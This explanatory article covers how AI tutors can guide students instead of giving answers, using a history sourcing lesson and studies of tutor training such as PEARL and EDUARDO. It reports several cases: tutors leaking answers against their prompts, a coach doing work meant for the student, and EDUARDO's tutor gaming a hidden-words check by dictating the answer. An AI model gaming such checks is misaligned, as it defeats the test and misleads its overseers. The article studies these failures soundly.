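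In the last part of the loop, the tutor fades its help, mostly from one document to the next. If a student needed a hint to read I.H.'s preface, the tutor should wait a little longer before giving one about the next preface. After the student has checked a few authors unprompted, it should stop mentioning authors unless the student forgets. This requires some record of earlier sessions. Jon Cardoso-Silva, who teaches data science at the London School of Economics, objects to tutors that answer a question in week 10 just as they would have in week 2. *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026) describes a tutor that follows the teaching calendar and holds back material the course hasn't reached. A calendar is easier to build than a record of each student, but it fades help at the same speed for everyone.

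### Six moves, from least help to most

At each turn the tutor chooses how much to help.

| Move | Example from the Smith lesson | Fits when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you make of these two accounts?" | The student has a method and needs room to use it | The student has no idea what to look for |
| Pointed question | "When did Smith write each of them?" | The student knows how to do a step but skipped it | The student fills in the blank without seeing why it matters |
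| Hint | "Read what I.H. says before the story starts." | The student is looking in the wrong place | Hints come so readily that the student just waits for the next one |
| Supplying a document or fact | "By 1624 Pocahontas had visited England and died." | The student reasons well but lacks knowledge | The conclusion comes attached to the fact |
| Modeling the reasoning aloud | The tutor weighs one explanation, giving its reasons | The student has never seen it done | The tutor models the very judgment the student was about to make |
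| Telling | "Historians have doubts about the rescue because..." | The student has made a real attempt, or the point isn't what the lesson teaches | It comes before the student has judged anything |

Vanacore and colleagues report that expert human tutors rely heavily on the moves at the top of this table. They say things like "what else?" or "interesting choice", which leave the student to find the mistake. When a student is truly stuck, though, they take over the parts of the problem the student can't yet do so the student can work on the rest. They may demonstrate or explain, and explanations work best when the student then restates them in their own words.

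A tutor can explain too much even when the student hasn't asked. In one conversation from Cardoso-Silva's course, the tutor explained the reasons for a choice the student should have justified. This mistake is particularly serious in a lesson on evidence, because justification is most of what the student is there to practice.

### When to give help and when to withhold it

Teachers had argued for decades over how much help to give, with one camp favoring direct instruction and the other discovery, when Koedinger and Aleven named the problem the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes Koedinger and Aleven's view that neither camp will prove right in general. The two researchers expect progress to come from measuring how much help works best for a given goal and level of knowledge.

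*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) makes the best-known case against holding back guidance. It starts from the limits of working memory, which handles whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Working memory can hold about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and can probably work on only two or three at once. A person forgets them within about 30 seconds without rehearsing them. These limits don't apply to things a person already knows well. Chess masters can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look, but do no better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random.

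A novice searching for a solution therefore fills working memory with the search and has little left for learning from it. Kirschner and colleagues also argue that the way experts work in a field is a poor guide to how beginners should learn it, since experts draw on years of stored knowledge. They call the evidence for strong guidance "overwhelming and unambiguous" and say the advantage of guidance starts to shrink only when learners know enough to guide themselves.

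This applies well to a student comparing Smith's accounts, who has to keep in mind two dates, two versions of events, an editor who cut something and a colony that needed money. It is also a fair objection to any teacher who hands students a pile of documents and tells them to think like historians.

Kirschner and colleagues' argument for full guidance is weaker as a case for giving students the conclusion. The complete information they recommend is a full explanation of the concepts and procedures that students have to learn. In a lesson on sourcing, the procedure is how to question a document, so the tutor would show the student how to do that, preferably on a different document. A tutor that announces that the rescue is doubtful has taught the student something about Pocahontas but not how to question a document. Reisman's classes were not minimally guided either, since students received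 background teaching and modeling before they worked with documents.

Treating facts and judgments differently eases much of the dilemma. The tutor can supply facts the student couldn't have worked out from the documents, such as when Pocahontas died, and let the student decide what that date means for Smith's story. Lateral reading is an exception because finding the facts is the skill being taught.

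The tutor can start at different points in the table, depending on the student's experience. With a student who has never questioned a source, it should probably begin with modeling, then move to hints and finally to open questions. A student who has done this many times can start with the open question. Both students still have to make a first judgment, but the beginner makes it after seeing one example.

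A question works as a scaffold only if it makes the student's work easier by narrowing the problem. Suppose a student says that Smith's account seems reliable, and the tutor asks what makes a source reliable, then how one might find out, then why the student thinks so. The student now has three more things to keep in mind and has learned nothing new. Researchers call it wheel-spinning when students keep working at a skill without getting closer to mastering it. A user of Bink and colleagues' copilot complained of much the same thing.

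One BungoBot conversation shows the difference. The tutor asked eleven questions about a single sentence, the opening of a medieval tale about a man known as Lazy Tarō. Several were about grammatical labels, and the student twice brushed them aside, once with "That is irrelevant to me right now." Then the student asked a very good question, which was how the sentence would differ without the word *koso*. BungoBot said that the word adds strong emphasis and asked what emphasizing the man's name might suggest about him. The student worked out that his personality might not match it. Supplying one fact got the student to an interpretation that the questions about labels had not. (The labels were a legitimate part of the seminar, so this doesn't make those questions pointless.)

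A sensible rule is for the tutor to move one row down the table after two questions in a row without progress. Two is a guess, as no experiment has compared different limits.

### Two replies to the same student

Suppose a 16-year-old has I.H.'s preface and extracts from both of Smith's books on the screen. The tutor begins with an open question, asking whether Pocahontas saved Smith's life and what the best reason is for thinking so. The student types, "Yes. He was there, and the second book has loads of detail."

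A poor reply would be "Great thinking! Historians actually have doubts, though, because the 1608 account doesn't mention the rescue and Pocahontas was famous by 1624. How does that change your view?"

This reply counts as telling, even though it ends with a question. Everything in it is true, but the tutor has already compared the accounts and put the later one in context, so the student only has to type something like "I guess he made it up". The praise doesn't help either, because it doesn't say which of the two reasons was good.

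Here is a better reply to the same message: "Being there is a good reason to listen to him. He was there for the 1608 account too. What happens at Powhatan's house in that one?"

With this pointed question, the tutor tells the student which reason holds up and sends them back to a text they have ignored, where they can see for themselves that it doesn't mention the rescue. The remark about detail was a bad reason, but the tutor can leave it until the student has dealt with the missing account.

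The student reads and writes back, "Powhatan gives him food and lets him go. No Pocahontas. So he made it up." The student has made progress by comparing the accounts, but has jumped from one verdict to its opposite. The tutor returns to an open question: "That's one explanation. What else could explain the gap?" The student suggests that Smith didn't want to scare people in England, then runs out of ideas. The tutor gives a hint to look at what I.H. says about the letter. The student finds that I.H. left something out and realizes that it could have been the rescue.

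The student now has three explanations and no way to choose between them. The tutor models how to test one: "If Smith wanted to hide the danger, I'd expect him to hide all of it. But he tells his friend that a man came at him with a sword, so I'd count that against your idea that he didn't want to scare people, though it doesn't rule it out. Can you test the idea that he added the rescue later?" The student asks why Smith would bother after so many years. The tutor says that by 1624 Pocahontas had become famous, visited England and died, but doesn't explain what follows from this.

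The student might conclude, "He probably exaggerated, but I can't prove it, because I.H. cut stuff." Another student might weigh the same evidence and decide that the rescue probably happened, and the tutor should accept that too. The tutor shows how a historian might weigh the accounts only after the student has reached a conclusion, and then asks where the student's reasons differ. With the next pair of documents, the tutor waits to see whether the student reads the preface without a hint.

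### A sample system prompt

A teacher could get some of this behavior from a general chatbot with a system prompt along these lines:

> You are helping a high school student judge whether Pocahontas saved John Smith. The student has extracts from Smith's 1608 and 1624 books and the 1608 preface by I.H. Before you help, ask for the student's own judgment and one reason from the documents. Then work out what the student's reasoning is missing: who wrote the document and why, a comparison with the other account, the circumstances at the time, or a fact the student couldn't know. If you can't tell, ask. Give the least help that will get the student moving, and give more if two replies in a row don't work. Ask one question at a time, counting a two-part question as two. Supply dates and background freely, but don't say what they prove. Accept any conclusion that fits the evidence, and say where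 historians disagree. If the student asks for the answer, explain that you will show how a historian might weigh the evidence once they have given a conclusion and two reasons, and tell them which of these they still need to give.

The rule against two-part questions comes from experience with BungoBot, which kept asking several questions at once. Stilerman and colleagues found that models, especially the smaller and cheaper ones, often failed to follow shorter versions of the rule, so their version ends by repeating the command. They built the whole prompt this way, over weeks of student complaints. It was repetitive and badly organized, but it worked better than the versions they had tidied up.

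A tutor doesn't always follow its prompt, as the answer leakage in Chen and colleagues' proof course showed. The line about disagreement is unreliable too. Stilerman and colleagues' sample prompt includes an instruction to acknowledge ambiguity, but when a student asked about a verb in a poem that has long puzzled scholars, BungoBot argued for one reading and then the other with equal confidence. Before a lesson, the teacher should spend ten minutes trying to get the answer out of the tutor, as a bored student would, and try a few wrong answers too, using the same model the students will get. At Stanford, students who used up their daily allowance of the stronger model were moved to a weaker, much less reliable one.

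### What the companies' tutor modes do

Most students will use the tutor modes that come with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and will never use a tutor whose prompt was written for their lesson. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced these modes within a few months of one another in 2025.

Anthropic was the first to release such a mode, a Learning mode for universities, in April. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), Claude asks how the student would approach a problem instead of solving it, and follows up with questions such as "What evidence supports your conclusion?" Of all the companies' examples, this question is the closest to evidential reasoning, but it is open-ended and helps only students who know what good evidence looks like. Anthropic later made the mode available to everyone as an option in a style menu, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's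 learning mode to regular users and devs*.

OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mode that offers guiding questions, hints, prompts for reflection and quizzes, adjusted to the student's skill and earlier chats. Study mode ran on a system prompt that OpenAI wrote with teachers and other experts. OpenAI admitted that this approach would cause some inconsistent behavior and mistakes, and planned to train the behavior into its models later. A more recent help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, lists the mode as available on every plan and with every model.

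Heymans (2025) writes in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that Google, by contrast, trained models for its Guided Learning mode because better prompting alone did not produce a good learning tool.

These announcements describe intentions. OpenAI's includes three enthusiastic college students, and none of the three reports an unaided test of what students learned.

In an independent trial, Gemini's Learning Coach did work it had planned for the student to do, a problem the announcements wouldn't lead a teacher to expect. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* describes Learning Coach as the tool that Guided Learning grew out of. *How effective are AI tutors for social studies students?*, by Becca Horowitz of the OER Project, which publishes free history courses, describes how she posed as a student who had to draw a map of the causes of revolutions. The coach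 explained the difference between long-term and short-term causes and sensibly planned for the student to choose a revolution, brainstorm its causes and sort them into categories. It then chose the revolution and brainstormed the causes itself, leaving her to do the sorting.

It left her the easiest part of the work, much as Althea had left people to agree with its assessments. When she asked instead for a study guide for a group preparing a document-based essay, the result was more useful, but parts were already filled in, including an example thesis. She suggests covering the thesis with a notecard until the group has written its own. She also wonders whether teachers should train students to start by saying they want to try before seeing answers or examples. Horowitz calls her test unscientific, and it was one person trying an older tool. The failure is still worth looking for in any tutor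 mode, because a student sorting a list of ready-made causes looks busy and may feel that they are learning.

A student who doesn't want to be tutored can usually turn the tutoring off. When a student asks for the answer in study mode, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025). But the student can turn the mode off mid-conversation, and OpenAI told Education Week (2025) that it had no guardrails against this. Gemini users can also switch back easily, McKay notes in *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini*, and Claude's mode is one choice in a menu.

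In the second half of 2026 the companies began to take some of this choice away from younger students. ChatGPT for Teens is supposed to recognize homework requests and steer the student toward working out the answer, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave*, an opinion piece from August. In November, Google announced that Gemini would be off by default in Google Classroom, its platform for schools, and would run in Guided Learning mode when a school turned it on. Guided Learning will also replace the AI summaries in Google Search on school accounts, though for now this is a pilot in selected American schools, as Hugo Rojas (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*. Schools that want no AI will have to give up Google Search. Critics quoted by Meltzer say this isn't a real choice. Losing search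 would be especially bad for lateral reading, which students can hardly practice without a search engine.

Defaults like these matter because most people don't change them, but they don't apply to a student's own phone. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that reviews technology for families, also found that people could easily get the school version of Gemini to complete assignments. The group has not reviewed Guided Learning separately, but it told Meltzer's readers that the original version showed promise.

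### A Socratic chatbot and a general one

In *Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots*, Su, Zhang and Feng (2026) studied whether students work differently when a chatbot asks questions instead of answering them. They gave 48 girls in Hong Kong, aged 11 to 14, two science problems, such as whether a tank would overflow if someone dropped in a diamond. Each girl solved one problem with a general chatbot and the other with a Socratic version instructed to guide her with questions and avoid direct answers. Both chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked identical. One class used the general chatbot first and the other used it second.

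The girls sent more messages to the Socratic chatbot than to the general one (21.2 on average, against 12.2), and those messages were more varied. They mostly answered the Socratic chatbot's questions and sometimes revised their solutions after its feedback. With the general chatbot, they tended to paste in the problem or ask for translations.

Su and colleagues conclude that the Socratic chatbot produced deeper engagement and less offloading. Some of the difference was bound to appear because of how the study classified messages. Answering the chatbot's follow-up questions counted as engagement, and only the Socratic chatbot was built to ask them. Requests for translation counted as low engagement, but the Socratic chatbot provided translations without being asked. The message counts are therefore weak evidence that students were thinking harder.

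The solutions averaged 3.3 out of 6 with the Socratic chatbot and 2.9 with the general one, a difference that could easily be chance. Roughly, the data are compatible with anything from a quarter-point loss to a full-point gain from using the Socratic chatbot. Su and colleagues suggest that students using the general chatbot may have kept up by copying its largely complete answers. That is possible, but it would be odd for copied answers to earn only about half marks.

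The study didn't test students without a chatbot's help, so it can't show which chatbot taught more. But it suggests that a class can use a Socratic chatbot for 35 minutes without giving up or doing noticeably worse work. That is a better result than Bink and colleagues got with their copilot, perhaps because the Socratic chatbot could draw on the science textbook and led students step by step to a solution.

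### Students who just want the answer

Students are more patient in a study with a researcher in the room than at home with an essay due. In Cardoso-Silva's course, 47 of 103 students shared logs of their conversations with the tutor. Their use clustered around deadlines, and most of the messages he has coded so far asked for assignment guidance or technical help. Other students don't use a tutor at all. In 2024, Sal Khan, whose organization built the well-funded Socratic tutor Khanmigo, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education had ever seen. By April 2026, as Cardoso-Silva recounts, Khan was saying that it had been a non-event for many students.

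Students can evade the tutor's question by refusing to answer, guessing repeatedly, pasting it into another chatbot, or typing "idk" until the hints add up to an answer. Researchers on older tutoring software call this last tactic "gaming the system." They built programs that could detect it fairly accurately, but Vanacore and colleagues point out that developers mostly saved the results for research and did not have the tutor respond.

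The right response to "I don't know" depends on why the student says it. A student who is lost needs more help, while one who is hurrying needs a smaller task. The tutor can find out which it is by asking an easy, specific question, such as "Which of the two books came out first?" A lost student can usually answer that and carry on from there, but a student who types "idk" again probably hasn't looked at the documents. In Stilerman and colleagues' sample prompt, the tutor sends students to the dictionary if they don't know which class a verb belongs to or keep guessing wrong. In a history lesson, the equivalent is to send them back to a particular line of the preface.

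A student can also be impatient because the tutor's approach isn't helping. BungoBot's student was right that the grammatical labels weren't helping them understand the sentence, and the tutor did well to move on when asked.

The tutor should require a first attempt so that students can't just paste in the assignment and wait for an answer. The attempt should be small, perhaps one sentence of judgment and a phrase from the document that supports it. Ordinary software can check that the phrase appears in the document, so the tutor doesn't depend on the model to enforce the rule, but it can't check whether the reason is good or the student's own. Some beginners won't be able to produce an attempt, so after one or two failures the tutor should demonstrate the reasoning on another document and ask again. Students also shouldn't wait long for help, given how Fischer and colleagues' students fared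 when they had to read alone first.

The other remedy is to tell students how they will get to the answer. If a tutor only replies with more questions, students have no reason to believe that the conversation will end, so it makes sense for them to switch modes. A tutor can instead say, "Give me your conclusion and two reasons, and then I'll show you how a historian weighed it," which asks for perhaps five minutes of work. Some students will type two careless reasons to get to the end. The tutor can then point out what is wrong with those reasons, which is still more feedback than the students would have had from a finished paragraph.

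Neither remedy will stop a student who cares only about the mark from using ChatGPT in another tab. Teachers can do more about that than the tutor can, by having students do part of the work in class or explain their reasons aloud. BungoBot didn't have this problem, even though its use was optional, nobody graded it, and the instructor couldn't see the conversations. Its users, students in a Stanford seminar, had to read their texts aloud and translate them in front of the class, so an answer they didn't understand would have helped them little.

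## Training a model to guide instead of answer

Developers can use a system prompt to tell a chatbot to act as a tutor, but the prompt doesn't change the underlying model. In Chen and colleagues' proof course, the chatbot gave away steps despite its instructions. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models to tutor. Almost all of them worked on mathematics, so their methods would need changes to produce a tutor that teaches students to weigh evidence.

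### Why models answer by default

Both main stages of a chatbot's training favor giving answers. In the first, the model learns to predict text in which an answer usually follows a question. In the second, people compare replies, and a separate program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

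The raters usually judge a single reply without seeing the rest of the conversation. Suppose a student asks whether Pocahontas saved John Smith. One reply sets out both accounts in three clear paragraphs, and another asks what happens at Powhatan's house in the 1608 version. The question is the better reply only if the next few exchanges go well. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) point out in *The Assistance Dilemma* that this kind of rating penalizes a question that helps the student several turns later.

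Language models have a strong tendency to answer directly. *Beyond Direct Answering* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 10,512 questions that Chinese primary-school children had typed into a science website. Every model tested, small or large, used the key scientific terms in its first reply more than 96 percent of the time. A child who asks why the sky is blue reads "Rayleigh scattering" before getting a guiding question, such as what color the sky turns at sunset. Most adults who ask why the sky is blue want the direct answer, so developers have little reason to change the default for everyone.

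### Four ways to change the behavior

Prompting is the cheapest method, and it can work well. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 76 students of English at an Italian high school. The teacher supplied each exercise with its purpose and a description, GPT-4 drafted a teaching plan, and a second prompt instructed GPT-4 to carry out the plan in conversation. Some exercises had no single right answer, such as comparing war poems by Rupert Brooke and Wilfred Owen. Students liked this better than ordinary homework, and one group learned significantly more. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss for the others.

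Macina and colleagues compared the effects of prompting and training on one open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They replayed moments from real tutoring sessions with a language model playing the student, and a judge model scored each tutor from 0 to 1. With a plain prompt, the untrained model scored 0.60 for scaffolding and 0.52 for not helping too much, while the trained version scored 0.96 and 0.76. When the prompt also explained what the judge would look for, the untrained model scored 0.90 and 0.81. With that same prompt, the trained version scored 0.98 and 0.86, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, scored 0.98 and 0.97.

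A detailed prompt helped this model about as much as training did. The comparison slightly favors prompting, because the prompt gave the tutor the judge's marking scheme. The simulated students also weren't trying to wear the tutor down, as a teenager with an essay due might. Training had one clear practical advantage. The trained tutor wrote far less hidden reasoning before each reply, so students would wait less.

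Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples, in this case tutoring dialogues, so that it learns to imitate them. Good dialogues are scarce, and many groups have a stronger model write them. Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities the model already had. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model's score fell from 86.8 to 79.5 percent on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and from 75.4 to 66.0 percent on harder ones, after it was fine-tuned this way.

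Preference training uses comparisons between better and worse replies instead of examples to copy. Google's best-known project of this kind is *LearnLM* (2024). After talking to schools and education companies, its developers concluded that nobody could define ideal tutoring for every subject and age, so they trained the model to follow a teacher's instructions about how to teach. Every training conversation began with a system prompt describing the specific teaching behavior in it, and raters judged how well each reply followed the prompt. Vague prompts were counterproductive because the model learned to ignore them. The team mixed this material into Gemini's ordinary training so that the model wouldn't forget other skills.

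Educators who compared conversations preferred LearnLM to the Gemini model it came from by an average of 13 percent on the team's measure of preference strength, and to GPT-4o by 31 percent. Adults with tutoring experience played the students, so these preferences don't show which model teaches more.

Reinforcement learning can also score a whole conversation, including the later turns. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had their tutor discuss a mathematics problem with a simulated student, then tested how often the student could solve it. The score was the share of correct solutions, minus a penalty if any of the models judging the conversation found that the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful.

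Suppose a student solves the problem 90 percent of the time after hearing the answer and 50 percent of the time after getting hints. If the tutor model is rewarded only for solved problems, its average reward is 0.9 for giving the answer and 0.5 for giving hints. A penalty of 0.75 for giving the answer lowers that 0.9 to 0.15, so giving hints earns the higher reward.

| Tutor | Gain in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
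|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuned on accepted conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Preference training on accepted and rejected conversations | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Fine-tuning and preference training did not reduce answer leaks, at least on this small model. Reinforcement learning did, with little loss in the model's own mathematical ability. LearnLM almost never leaked answers, but its students hardly improved, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that it withholds too much.

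That may be unfair to LearnLM. The test used the same problem students had just discussed, and they could still see the conversation, so they could do well by copying. The first column therefore reflects both how well the tutor taught and how much of the answer it gave away.

### PEARL

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most elaborate attempt to score several aspects of tutoring at once. They fine-tuned an open model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 193,000 dialogues written by a stronger model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

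PEARL simulates a student using an explicit record of the student's mastery of each piece of knowledge needed to solve a mathematics problem. For each problem, a language model lists these pieces, and fixed rules link them into a network of prerequisites. Each student starts with a mastery level for every piece and a profile covering activeness, perseverance, comprehension, ability to express ideas, and attention. At every turn, the simulator updates the mastery record and selects the student's next action, such as trying a step, asking for help or drifting off topic. A language model then writes a reply to match.

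Keeping this record separate from the writing lets the researchers have the tutor hold eight conversations about the same problem with students who start out identical. Training then favors whatever the better conversations have in common.

A judge model reads each complete conversation and scores it on eight dimensions, including accuracy and emotional support. The tutor leaks if it reveals the answer or a key step before the student has had a fair chance to work it out, and it partially leaks if its hints are so specific that the student only has checking left to do. The tutor may explain directly once the student has made enough attempts, is persistently stuck or asks for an explanation.

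Four steps turn the judge's marks into a training signal.

1. If the tutoring was unfinished, every mark becomes zero, whatever the quality of the questions. This stops the tutor from earning credit for a promising opening that goes nowhere.
2. The marks within each dimension become an average, and the program rounds it to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Averages of 0.66 and 0.74 both become 0.7, so small wobbles in the judge's marking don't matter.
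3. Long conversations lose a little. Each rounded score sits in the middle of a bin, and the bin for 0.7 starts at 0.6. Only the part of the score above the start of the bin shrinks, and it shrinks once for every turn beyond the shortest finished conversation in the group.
4. Within each dimension, the program subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages the eight results into a single number, called the advantage, which tells the training how strongly to encourage or discourage that conversation.

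The formula for the third step is *start of bin + (score − start of bin) × γ^extra turns*, where γ (gamma) is a number no greater than 1 that sets how fast the score shrinks. For a score of 0.7 in a bin that starts at 0.6, with two extra turns and an illustrative γ of 0.9, the result is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.681. Chang and colleagues used a γ of 0.98, which shrinks the score less, to 0.696. The score can't drop below 0.6 however long the conversation is, so a slow conversation in this bin still scores higher than a fast one in the bin below, which gets at most 0.5.

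The fourth step keeps one dimension from dominating because its scores vary more. It also makes the turn penalty much stronger than it looks. Suppose all eight conversations score 0.7 on some dimension, but four take two extra turns and the penalty lowers their scores to 0.681. After division by the standard deviation, the short conversations get +1 and the long ones −1, as if they had scored 0.9 and 0.1. So when the judge gives conversations equal scores for quality, training pushes at full strength toward brevity. This probably explains why such a mild penalty cut the average conversation from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The judge's guidance score fell from 93.3 to 88.6 at the same time.

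The next table gives scores from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that was not used in training. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were prompted to teach Socratically.

| Dimension | What the judge looks for | Before training | After PEARL | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct explanations and feedback | 85.7 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| Leakage control | No answer or key step too early | 41.1 | 76.5 | 51.6 | 80.4 |
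| Completeness | Covers the steps and reaches an end | 92.2 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Cognitive load | Short, clear and relevant replies | 72.3 | 86.9 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Guidance | Questions that leave the work to the student | 73.1 | 77.3 | 85.5 | 95.4 |
| Metacognition | Student explains, checks and finds mistakes | 37.0 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 57.8 |
| Adaptivity | Changes approach when the student is stuck | 60.9 | 73.5 | 90.0 | 97.3 |
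| Emotional support | Treats mistakes as part of learning | 90.7 | 93.3 | 94.6 | 98.3 |
| Average | | 69.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 90.4 |

The gains in leakage control and metacognition are large. PEARL is considerably less likely to leak answers than GPT-5.1, a much more capable model, which suggests that capability and a Socratic prompt aren't enough to prevent leaks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash did better than PEARL on most other dimensions, and their makers have since released newer models.

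The outside judge is not fully independent, because it is a later version of Gemini 3 Pro, the model whose marks the training judge learned from. The two judges may therefore make the same mistakes. A blind comparison by experienced teachers is better evidence. With a tie counted as half a win, PEARL won 66 percent of comparisons with the model it started from, but only 43 percent with GPT-5.1 and 41 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. No real students used any of these tutors in the study.

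### Does it help to penalize leaks?

To build the tutor HeuristicEdu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 797 dialogues about children's science questions. About half came from real conversations on the website, and the rest were invented. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the tutor for raising the level of thinking, on a six-step scale from remembering a fact to creating something new, and for engagement, which a program detected from surface features such as analogies and rhetorical questions. They could also include a penalty for using a key term too early.

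The tutor could repeat a key term without penalty if the child had said it first. A child who asks why photosynthesis needs chlorophyll has already used both words, so avoiding them would only make the tutor sound strange.

The researchers counted a conversation as a success if a simulated child put the main idea into words within four rounds and the tutor never used a key term. The model succeeded on 9 of 30 test questions with only a Socratic prompt, 15 after fine-tuning, and 19 after reinforcement learning without a penalty for using key terms. With the penalty, it succeeded on only 13, and the number of conversations in which it used a key term rose from 4 to 7.

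Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty is harmful as a training signal, perhaps because it discourages useful scientific vocabulary along with the answers. That is plausible, but a difference of 19 versus 13 out of 30 could easily be chance. They also report that a model ten times larger failed on every question, but that model apparently had no Socratic prompt, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

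Macina and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with better evidence. Their training method, EDUARDO, tests the simulated student on a new version of the problem. During the test, the student can see its own earlier messages but not the tutor's. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. If the student could solve 25 percent of such problems before the conversation and 55 percent after it, it gained 30 of a possible 75 percentage points, so the reward is 0.4.

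The tutor kept leaking solutions even though such a test ought to make leaking pointless. Without a rule against it, the smallest version of the tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of 494 conversations, and its students gained 0.23. With a rule that gave a fixed low score to any conversation containing a leak or an error, it did so in 31 percent, and its students gained 0.25. The simulated student did about equally well either way, so the test itself did not push the tutor to stop leaking. Macina and colleagues write that training does not remove a behavior that carries no penalty.

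Each version was run only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference of 30 points over 494 conversations is unlikely to be due to chance. HeuristicEdu's penalty counted forbidden words and could be offset by other rewards, while EDUARDO's judge read the whole conversation and passed or failed it. A pass-or-fail rule based on meaning looks safer.

EDUARDO had two side effects that would matter in any subject. During development, the tutor got around the hidden-words test by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it, so the answer remained in the student's own turns. The researchers added a rule against dictation. The second side effect, which is harder to fix, is that the tutor completely stopped assigning independent work, though it asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before training (21.8 percent of its moves, up from 9.0). Each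 training conversation covered only one problem, so the tutor was never rewarded for fading its help, which benefits students over several problems.

### Simulated students who learn too easily

All these results depend on simulated students, most of which imitate real students poorly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real online conversations between middle schoolers and mathematics tutors and asked models to write the student's next message. When the real student made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt to act like a student made the same error 2 percent of the time. A small model fine-tuned on real student messages did best, at 8 percent.

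A student simulator also has to make the mistakes real students make. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) compares real learners with models that imitate them. On questions from ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, the weakest third of real students got 22 percent right and the strongest third got 61 percent. Models told to play either group got 83 percent. In one algebra exchange, a real learner expanded 3(n − 4) as 3n − 4, while all the role-playing models expanded it correctly. A simulator built from records of students' past behavior reproduced this mistake and came much closer to the real scores.

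PEARL's simulator is more varied than the older ones that Chang and colleagues tested against it, and human experts could tell its replies from real ones only 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. But its simulated students were wrong in only 4.5 percent of their turns and partly right in another 25 percent. EDUARDO uses a small model that gets many problems wrong on its own, so the model doesn't have to pretend to make mistakes. These errors are genuine, but they are a language model's errors, and the model is never bored or embarrassed as a real student can be.

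A tutor trained on simulated students that learn too easily is rewarded for teaching that had no effect. It may also learn that one vague question is enough, because a student model that already knows the answer will give it with little prompting. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of 88 tutoring studies, describes this leaking of the model's own competence as one of several ways that simulated students make tutors look better than they are. Only ten of the 88 studies measured learning in people.

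### What changes when there is no answer key

In mathematics, the trainer can check for a right answer, but Smith's accounts support more than one careful conclusion. Rewarding a single "correct" conclusion would therefore train the tutor to push students toward it, and rewarding any confident conclusion would be worse.

In *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) trained part of a tutor on open-ended subjects. Their system breaks a topic such as tariffs and sanctions into a network of subtopics, and a small program learns which to teach next. The program trains on a student simulated by a formula, in which the chance of a good answer rises by the same amount with every turn spent on a subtopic, whatever the tutor says. The program can therefore learn about order and timing, but not how to ask good questions.

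Adak and colleagues found that the field concentrates on mathematics, programming and other subjects where correctness is easy to check. No published system appears to reward a tutor for sourcing, corroboration or contextualization. Such a system could borrow much from EDUARDO and PEARL, but the design below is a proposal that nobody has built.

After each lesson, the simulated student would get a new set of documents, with the tutor's words hidden, and write a conclusion with reasons. A judge model would score the reasons. These are examples for Smith's books:

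| Skill | What earns credit | Full credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Linking who made a document, or why, to how far it can be trusted | "I.H. left part out, so the rescue could have been in that part." | "I.H. published it." |
| Corroboration | Comparing accounts and asking whether they are independent | "Both books have the feast, but Smith wrote both." | "Both books have the feast, so it's true." |
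| Contextualization | Linking the circumstances to what the author would write | "She was famous by 1624, so the story would help his book." | "People lied more back then." |

Reaching a particular conclusion would earn no credit. A conclusion would lose credit only if it were stated with more certainty than the documents support, as in "he definitely made it up".

We can test the criteria on paper with the 16-year-old who trusted Smith because the second book had loads of detail. After the poor reply, in which the tutor lists every problem with the rescue, the student might write "I guess he made it up". A grader that sees only the student's words would give this zero on all three skills. After the better conversation, the student might write "He probably exaggerated, but I can't prove it, because I.H. cut stuff", which earns full credit for sourcing. A student who concludes that the rescue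 probably happened, and explains that it is missing from the 1608 account because I.H. cut it, should earn the same credit.

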